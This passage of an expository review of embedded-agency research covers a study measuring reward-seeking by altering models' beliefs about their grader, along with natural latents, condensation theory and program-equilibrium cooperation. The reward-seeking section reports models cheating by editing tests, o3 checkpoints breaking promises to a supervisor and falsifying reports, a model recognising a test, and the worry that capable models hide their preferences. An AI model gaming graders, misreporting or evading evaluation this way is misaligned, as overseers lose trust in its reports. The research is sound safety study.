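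Sokoban is an unusually convenient case because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so a plan looks like a route across the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a differently designed network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but both cases are still much simpler than a general-purpose language model. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

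### Conflicting beliefs about the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, both kinds of model give the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about the grader.

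Højmark and colleagues began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be a reward-seeker, but it may also have inferred that users like them. They saw this kind of inference in an early experiment, in which they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which EU law favored comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

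Their solution was to put the two preferences in conflict:

| What the model believes | A model that follows the grader writes | A model that follows users writes |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |
| The grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Comprehensions | Loops |
| The grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Loops | Comprehensions |

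Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and users don't, and another copy to believe the reverse. They used thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described these preferences but not how AI models respond to them, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example. The measure is how often the first copy writes comprehensions minus how often the second does. It would be 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both.

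It would be simpler to state the preferences in the prompt, but models may recognize this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training, and note that the original model already leaned toward the grader. Their explanation is plausible because the training did move the results toward users. The mismatch still suggests that a change in the measure is more reliable than its value for a single model.

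They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets.

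Højmark and colleagues then used the method to study honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
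| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise nearly as often before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore didn't make it less honest, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise far more often. The early checkpoint's behavior depended much less on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

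This is the closest of these experiments to the "treacherous turn" in the 2018 text. MIRI describes a mesa-optimizer that becomes aware of the base optimizer and does well only so that training will keep it, while it looks for signs that training is over. The late o3 checkpoint adjusted its behavior to what it believed about its grader. But Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks reward to protect another goal. Only the second fits MIRI's description, and the method can't be used to distinguish them. One training run also can't show how common the trend is.

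### Goals that tests can miss

Each of these studies starts with a goal the researchers already had in mind, such as a tall tower, a square on a grid or a grader's approval. A system might have some other goal that produces good results for now. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Neither tests of its cleaning nor a probe for whether it tracks the dirt's location would reveal the problem. A more capable version of the robot could be less useful, because it might learn that the dirt still exists and stop cleaning.

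Rare behavior is also difficult to detect. In its text, MIRI considers repeatedly simulating the end of training to see whether a mesa-optimizer changes its behavior. But machine learning usually aims for good average performance, while a treacherous turn could be a single failure at the worst possible moment. Højmark and colleagues based each of their promise-breaking figures on about 300 runs. If a model did something harmful in one run out of 10,000, 300 runs would have a 97% chance of missing it.

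Looking inside a network could reveal such behavior before it happens, but researchers have explained planning in this kind of detail only in small networks. Researchers can also change a model's beliefs to create a situation it would rarely meet otherwise. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a more capable model might notice the change and hide its real preferences.

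## Abstraction and concepts that different observers share

Most of the probes in those studies tested for things people already have words for, such as a wall, a goal square or a planned push. They would have detected little in a network that represented its world with different concepts. The 2018 text describes an agent that keeps several models of the world at different levels of detail, but leaves open which high-level summaries are worth keeping and whether another mind would choose the same ones.

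The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a reason to doubt that different observers would share concepts. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to signs that minds tend to agree anyway. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before hearing it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and engineers have had some success merging different networks into one.

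### Keeping what matters far away

John Wentworth, who thinks a theory of abstraction would cover most of the 2018 list, began with how people use abstraction every day. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes abstraction as summarizing whatever information in one part of the world is relevant "far away" and discarding the rest.

A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, and their collisions soon scramble almost everything we could measure about each one. So the temperature, pressure and volume predict what the gas will do at the other end of the container a little later nearly as well as the most detailed measurements we could make.

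Wentworth argues that such short summaries must exist fairly often, or science could not work the way it does. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different kinds of mind converge on approximately the same ones. The hypothesis is about actual minds, so mathematics alone can't establish it, but we can prove when one observer's summaries will translate into another's.

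### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observed ones. Suppose we divide our observations into two parts, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other. The error is the mutual information that remains, I(X<sub>1</sub>; X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
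- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone. The error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see one part, H(Λ | X<sub>1</sub>) or H(Λ | X<sub>2</sub>), whichever is larger.

Both errors are in bits, and an exact natural latent has zero for both.

Suppose we flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and split the flips into two halves of 500. If the first half is mostly heads, the second probably will be too. The halves share about 3.4 bits of information, but once we know the bias, the flips are independent and the halves share no information. We can estimate the bias to within about 0.02 from either half, so the two estimates will usually be close.

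No finite number of flips reveals every digit of the bias, so the exact bias can't strictly meet the redundancy condition. We can compare it with cruder and more detailed summaries:

| What we keep | Information the halves still share | Uncertainty about it after seeing one half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 bits | 0 bits |
| Which side the coin favors | 2.5 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Which of ten equal ranges contains the bias | 0.6 bits | 0.4 bits |
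| The exact bias | 0 bits | Unlimited |
| Every flip in the first half | 0 bits | 361 bits, if we see only the second half |

The coin's favored side is easy to work out from either half, but it fails mediation. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both favor heads, so knowing the favored side still leaves a lot to learn about the second half from the first. The complete record of the first half mediates perfectly, since once we have it there is nothing left to learn about that half, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second. The ten ranges come closest to meeting both conditions.

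How we group the observations also matters. If we treated each of the 1,000 flips as a separate part, redundancy would fail badly, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping for this kind of problem.

Their example from physics is temperature. Any reasonably large chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature as any other, and once we know the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are approximately independent.

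### When one observer's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who each explain the same observations with latent variables of their own. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, although she doesn't know which latent Bob uses. They make three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible combination of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>.
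2. They agree on how to divide the observations into those two parts.
3. Each observer's latent mediates between the parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know Bob's latent. X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are then independent, so anything we calculate from X<sub>1</sub> is independent of anything we calculate from X<sub>2</sub>. But we can calculate Alice's latent from either one, which makes it independent of itself. Only a quantity that can't vary is independent of itself, so Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

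For the other direction, Bob might use X<sub>1</sub> as his latent, since it trivially mediates. We would then have to be able to work out Alice's latent from X<sub>1</sub>. Bob might equally use X<sub>2</sub>, so we must also be able to work out Alice's latent from X<sub>2</sub>. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The third assumption rules out an empty answer. A latent that never varies translates into every other model, but it explains nothing.

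The result still holds approximately when the conditions have small errors. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the mediation error of Bob's latent plus twice the redundancy error of Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the coin's bias. After seeing the second batch, we have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. The bias mediates exactly, so the uncertainty about Alice's latent given the bias can be at most about 0.12 bits. It is actually about 0.04 bits.

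The translation may go in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the complete record of the first half, he can estimate the coin's bias from it, but Alice can't recover his record from the bias. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

These are strong assumptions. Two people rarely assign exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a useful natural latent exists for a given set of observations. It also puts no limit on how hard the translation is to compute. Bob's latent could determine Alice's the way an encrypted message and its key determine the original text, which would be little help to someone who didn't know how to decrypt it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

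They also give two reasons to expect real minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates, which suits a system that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest summary that every part of the observations contains, which suits a system that can't depend on any single input. Neither reason is a proof, but the first is more convincing because almost every mind has limited memory.

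### Noise and slightly different predictions

Exact natural latents almost never occur in a noisy world. Suppose two sensors report the same random bit. That bit is an exact natural latent if the sensors always agree, but if they disagree 1% of the time, no exact natural latent exists. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains this using two older measures of common information. Peter Gács and János Körner's measure is the most information that we can work out with certainty from either variable alone. Aaron Wyner's is the least information that accounts for all the dependence between the two variables. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal.

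*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates how close we can get. It uses a more forgiving measure of redundancy, which is how much the second view still teaches us about the concept after we have seen the first. The post calls this the remainder, and proves that for any two views

remainder for view 1 + remainder for view 2 = (information in the concept − information the views share) + mediation error.

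"Information in the concept" means the information that both views together provide about it. For our coin, 1,000 flips give about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the halves share about 3.4. The mediation error is zero, so the remainders add up to 1 bit, or 0.5 bits for each half.

More flips don't reduce this, because a second half always doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit of information, however large the sample was. The post gives a similar limit for two views that are noisy measurements with bell-shaped distributions. If their correlation is ρ, a concept that explains all of their agreement leaves a remainder of at least ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + ρ) bits for at least one of the views.

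| Correlation between the views | Information they share | Remainder if the concept explains it all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 0.50 bits |

The remainder grows as the views become more alike, then falls to zero when they are identical. It is a serious problem for shared concepts when the views overlap only a little, as in the first row, where it is larger than all the information the views share. It is less serious when they overlap more. In the last row, the shared information is more than five times the remainder, and this ratio would keep rising with more coin flips.

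The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two probability distributions with quite different natural latents, although an observer could move from one to the other after only 50 bits of evidence, as much as the results of 50 fair coin flips provide. The two distributions also have other natural latents that are closer to each other, so choosing latents carefully can help. But two observers could still end up with concepts that don't match just because they have seen different evidence.

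### Condensation

A natural latent is a single summary, but people's concepts come in large systems, in which "animal" applies to many things and "my neighbor's cat" applies to one. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with how to organize a whole system of concepts.

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how short a record can be if its reader has to decode all of it, whereas Eisenstat measures how much someone has to read to answer particular questions. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains Eisenstat's measure using an information desk. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The score is the total amount of text the clerk fetches, and lower is better.

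Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip chooses a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then an independent random choice, "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. That makes four bits in all, one for the topic and one more for each word. The table shows how much we have to read to find out one, two or all three words:

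| How we store the information | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| The topic in a notebook tagged with all three words, and each word's other bit in its own | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| The same, but with the topic tagged only for words 2 and 3 | 2 bits | 3 or 4 bits | 5 bits |

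The first method compresses well, but the clerk has to fetch everything to answer even the simplest question. The second repeats the topic. The third is as good as possible for every question, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. In the last row, the notebook for word 1 has to repeat the topic, so anyone who asks about word 1 together with another word reads the topic twice.

The topic is also an exact natural latent, because any one of the words reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. Suppose whoever writes the list prints each word in red or blue, always using the same color for words 2 and 3 but choosing the color of word 1 separately. The three words then no longer have an exact natural latent, because the topic doesn't account for the matching colors and word 1 doesn't reveal the color of words 2 and 3. Condensation handles this by adding a notebook for the shared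 color, tagged with words 2 and 3.

Eisenstat's conditions therefore differ from Wentworth and Lorell's in two main ways. He allows many latent variables, each relevant to its own set of observations, and he requires them to reconstruct the observations completely. So condensation also keeps information that belongs to only one observation, such as the choice between "cat" and "dog", which a natural latent leaves out.

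Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables approximately correspond. If both are perfect, then for any set of tags, the notebooks that have at least those tags contain the same combined information in each condensation, though the individual notebooks may divide it differently.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose there are three bits, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two bits are independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook, and each bit needs its own. The clerk then fetches three bits to answer all three questions, although two would be enough.

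Demski raises a broader objection to the information desk as a model of thinking. The clerk can do unlimited calculation without penalty, and has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. If the clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch, the most efficient method would be to write a separate answer for every combination of questions, and there would be no reason to form shared concepts. Demski suggests also penalizing storage, which would discourage so much repetition. This would be more realistic, since real minds have limited memory and time, but nobody has shown that Eisenstat's theorem would still hold.

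In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) tries to extend the theorem to less tidy cases. One is a point that moves randomly up or down at each step. An observer could summarize its path by recording where it was halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another observer could do the same at slightly different times. Their records wouldn't match one to one, but a few entries from one would nearly determine each entry in the other.

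A similar problem could arise when we look at a tree. We might want one latent variable for the tree's overall shape and others for its branches, but we partly learn the overall shape by looking at the branches. Eisenstat suspects that many natural scenes won't fit the stricter versions of the theory, and wants examples that are less artificial than dice and coins. This gap is significant because the theory is supposed to explain concepts such as "tree".

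### The observer's aims and senses

Both theories assume that the observers already share some variables. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski describes the common strategy, which is to argue that agents who agree on a few observables, such as scientific instrument readings, will also share abstract concepts if they meet some further conditions. The agents' aims and senses affect which observables they agree on.

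Pressure is useful to most of us because we care about how a gas behaves as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who cares only about the position of one molecule. One reply is that this person can't do any better, because collisions amplify tiny differences so quickly that predicting the molecule's position even a short time ahead would take impossibly precise measurements. Temperature, pressure and volume would still contain nearly everything we could learn from today's measurements about tomorrow's gas.

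The reply shows that these three numbers are a sufficient summary, but not that this person needs all of them. The shape of the container may be enough to predict where one molecule will be. The observer's senses also matter, because someone who could measure molecules precisely enough to follow their collisions would have reason to keep much more detail.

A better reply is that agents have a reason to learn widely useful summaries if they pursue many aims or don't yet know what they will need. In a game that reveals how to win only near the end, for example, a good player starts by gathering resources and information that would help with almost any objective. Such agents can also make up for the limits of their senses, as people have done by building cameras that detect infrared light, which human eyes can't see. Two agents with different senses could therefore eventually understand many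 of the same concepts.

This is plausible for very capable agents, but it shows only that they could learn our concepts if they had a reason to, not that they would use them by default. Training a network for one narrow task does much less to encourage it to learn summaries that would be useful for other tasks.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective. Eisenstat thinks agents can have a lot in common without there being one correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that condensation, as it stands, also gives conditions under which only one set of latent variables is correct, apart from relabeling. Once we choose the observations, whether a latent is natural or a condensation is perfect is a matter of fact, but neither theory specifies which observations to choose.

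### Evidence from trained networks

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) favors a more limited version of the hypothesis, in which networks come to agree about which items are close neighbors. To test this, researchers give two networks the same items, list the items that each network represents as most similar to a given one, and count how many appear on both lists. With 1,000 items and lists of ten, unrelated networks would share about 1% of their entries by chance.

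*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports this version. The match between neighbors held up across capable models and also appeared in models of video and text. The paper distinguishes this from the stricter requirement that distances match too. For example, two networks might both place "cat" next to "dog" but at different distances.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) provides evidence against the broader hypothesis. It compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between items in one network matches the pattern in another. A score of 1 means the patterns match completely. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864.

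Training therefore made the models less alike by this measure. The paper concludes that much of their similarity comes from their common architecture, and that what remains after training isn't evidence of a common model of reality. It presents this as a limit on the hypothesis rather than a refutation.

The result is a good reason not to treat a high similarity score as proof of shared concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts differ. A single overall score doesn't show which similarities two networks have in common. Two untrained networks can score high because both preserve simple similarities in their input, such as which texts contain the same words. Trained networks could score lower even though both preserve more interesting similarities, such as which texts have the same meaning.

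Neither kind of test checks for mediation, redundancy or efficient condensation. Kirchner came closer by calculating condensation scores for features in small language models. One set of features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. A third consisted of random directions.

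In artificial data with seven known yes-or-no facts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the true facts' score. It also did best on 50,000 openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But PCA did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. The autoencoder used a separate feature for each word, and four of these features provide only about 0.6 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word. On random passages from the web, no method found much shared information. Kirchner used word positions as the observations, and a given position has no consistent role in a random passage.

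These scores show which tools suit which data, but not whether separate systems find the same concepts. Kirchner suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best features agree in the way Eisenstat's theorem predicts, but had not yet run that test.

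## Agents that reason about each other

Agents that share concepts can still want different things, and each may have to guess what the others will do. The 2018 text discusses copies of an agent, predictors and the grain of truth problem, and mentions extortion and coordination. It leaves out the case where many people with different aims give tasks to many AI systems, which then have to deal with one another.

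The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. The argument for defecting looks weaker if the other player is an exact copy running the same code, because the two will make the same choice. MIRI considers treating an exact copy as fully under the agent's control and a merely similar agent as less under its control, but leaves open how this would work.

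A predictor can steer an agent by choosing which of several self-fulfilling predictions to announce. But the agent can limit what the predictor can make it do by deciding in advance how it would respond to each announcement.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses an action. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied these games in 2004. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

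One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies get 2 points each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. But this test is fragile, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, because two programs that do exactly the same thing will defect if one contains an extra space.

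A sturdier program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents this approach, which was developed at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, five years before the 2018 list. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls a version of this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

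When DUPOC plays a copy of itself, the two programs cooperate, provided they can search for long enough proofs. This outcome is harder to predict, because the first program will cooperate only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on what the second can prove about the first, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would find no proof and the programs would defect.

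The reason is Löb's theorem, which also explains why the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5. If a system can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true", it can prove the sentence. Here the sentence is "both programs cooperate". If it has a proof, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. We can establish this just by reading the code, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable and both programs cooperate.

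The proof of the theorem shows how the programs avoid an endless regress:

1. Write a sentence S that means "if S is provable, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with S itself, it can prove that both programs cooperate.
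3. If the system can prove that both programs cooperate, they will find a proof and cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S says, so we have now proved S.
4. Since S is provable, and S says that its own provability leads to cooperation, we have a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs can find this proof too.

### Proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program must eventually stop searching, so Critch proved a version for proofs of bounded length. Let p(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as "two copies of DUPOC cooperate if each searches for proofs of up to *k* characters". Suppose we can prove that, for every *k* above some size, p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters. If f(*k*) grows faster than the logarithm of *k*, a single proof establishes p(*k*) for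 every sufficiently large *k*.

For DUPOC, f(*k*) is *k*. Applying the general proof to a particular *k* adds little more than the digits of *k*, and a trillion has only 13 digits. So once *k* is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and both programs find it.

Critch and colleagues used this result to show that a program that seems nicer does worse. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", gives the other program the benefit of the doubt:

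| Program | What it never does | Result against a copy, if *k* is large |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Cooperate with a defector | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |

The argument for CUPOD is the same, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If a short enough proof shows that both programs defect, they will find it and defect, so the bounded theorem guarantees that there is such a proof. The limit on proof length can change what CUPOD does. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if it can search only proofs of up to 10 characters, because no proof is that short, but if it can search up to a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

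DUPOC's cooperation doesn't depend on matching text, so the two programs can be written differently. Neither has to be certain that the other will cooperate. In a randomized version, each program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*. If *q* is 0.95, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

Still, this is far from a practical way for AI systems to cooperate. Critch and colleagues' programs try every possible string in alphabetical order, and with 50 symbols there are more than 10<sup>169</sup> strings of just 100 characters. A program that tries likely proofs first could be much faster, but it was still an open problem in 2022 whether two DUPOCs could finish on an ordinary computer. It was also unknown what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD, though Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

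Letting agents read each other's code also doesn't solve extortion, because a program can commit to a threat as visibly as to a promise. Telling the two apart requires a fallback, meaning the outcome if the agents reach no agreement. The problem of choosing that fallback led Critch to study boundaries.

### Language models as players

Language models can read and write programs without searching for formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models understand other players' code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then ran the programs to find the correct answers.

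OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. So the models weren't just recognizing names such as "tit for tat". But predicting what a program does against a fixed opponent is much easier than predicting what it does against a program that is also predicting it. A player that misjudges one program in eight also lacks DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation.

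Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 write their own programs. In each of 10 stages, two agents submitted programs that could read each other and that played 10 rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could study its opponent's last one and the results so far. The researchers ran the whole experiment 10 times for each pairing of three kinds of agent:

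- One kind had instructions only to maximize its score.
- The second also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting its opponent.
- The third could use deception wherever it helped, including misleading code.

They used the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that color.

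The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints. But they didn't score much higher than their opponents in either game. The cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main ones to copy their opponents' methods. This suggests that readable code gives cooperative players some protection. The evidence is limited, though, because every agent used the same model, and a stronger model might hide its intentions from a weaker one more successfully.

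### How players can learn to predict each other

Players usually can't read each other's code, so they have to learn from what the others do. Suppose each player starts with a list of strategies the others might use, gives each strategy some probability, and plays the best response to those beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a list that includes the strategies such players actually use.

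Adding a missing strategy to the list may not help. If the first player's best response isn't on the second player's list, adding it changes the second player's beliefs and therefore the second player's best response. That new response may be missing from the first player's list, and adding it may change the first player's best response again.

Some short lists avoid this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on it cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. If one player is sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, its best response is to start in round 9, and that strategy is also on the list. But the list covers only one game and leaves out almost every other way of playing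 it.

A useful list of strategies should contain every strategy a computer program can carry out and the best responses to beliefs about those strategies. Reflective oracles make this possible. A program can query the oracle to find out whether some program, which may itself use the oracle, will produce a given output with probability greater than *p*. The oracle returns the correct answer if the probability is above or below *p*, and may return a random answer if it equals *p*.

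A program can query an oracle about whether it is more likely to print "heads" than "tails", then print whichever the oracle says is less likely. An oracle that always gives the same answer to this query is wrong. If the oracle instead answers "yes" half the time, the program prints "heads" with probability one half, so the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

The same method works in matching pennies, a game in which each player shows one side of a coin and the first player wins if the sides match. If a player thinks the other is even slightly more likely to show heads, it has a single best move, which the other could learn to predict and exploit. To play unpredictably, both players must be exactly indifferent between the two sides. The oracle can make them indifferent through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never finish, which affect the players' beliefs.

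The 2018 text describes reflective oracles as providing a very general solution, citing papers from 2015 and 2016. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 solution didn't correctly state or prove the result for the original problem, which economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor supply the missing proof. They show that in a known game that repeats forever, players who begin with beliefs over all the oracle-based strategies eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

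Some players don't know the game or even that other players exist. They may never learn enough if they always choose the action that seems best, because they may wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues have players use Thompson sampling instead. Each player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player is close to its best response approaches 100%.

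These strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of estimates that converges on the right answer, although we can't tell how close the current estimate is. This makes them closer to being computable than AIXI, whose exact form isn't limit-computable, but it doesn't guarantee that they would be usable in practice.

The most doubtful assumption is that all the players share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say this is hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The result also doesn't imply that the players will cooperate, because defecting in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium too.

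### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain how similarity could lead agents to cooperate. AIXI, which co-author Hutter devised, predicts what it will observe but treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. The agents in the new theory predict both their observations and their own actions. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent.

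An agent like this can treat its own action as evidence about other agents. Suppose it thinks another player will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs above, it expects 2*q* points if it cooperates and 3 − 2*q* if it defects:

| Chance that both choose the same | Expected points if it cooperates | Expected points if it defects |
|---|---|---|
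| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

It therefore cooperates if *q* is above 75%. This is one answer to MIRI's question about agents that are similar but not identical. The answer follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

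Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by the mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment, according to the agent's beliefs. If the mutual information is zero, the agent behaves just like one that leaves itself out of its model.

Meulemans and colleagues also argue that agents should expect some similarity between themselves and other agents from the start. Describing two agents that run different 1,000-bit programs takes about 2,000 bits, but if both run the same program, it takes only slightly more than 1,000. An agent that favors simple explanations, as AIXI does, will therefore give a world with two copies far more weight than any particular world with two different programs. They prove that such an agent always begins with some mutual information between its policy and its environment.

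The grain of truth problem for these agents has two solutions, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. The agents' predictions then converge on what happens. Their behavior converges on a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to itself.

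The equilibrium is subjective because it depends on what the agents believe about their similarity, and those beliefs can be wrong. An agent that always cooperates never finds out what would happen if it defected. If it plays repeatedly against a program that always cooperates, it might keep believing that the program is its twin and earn 2 points a round when it could earn 3 by defecting. Agents reach an equilibrium based on their true similarity only under further conditions.

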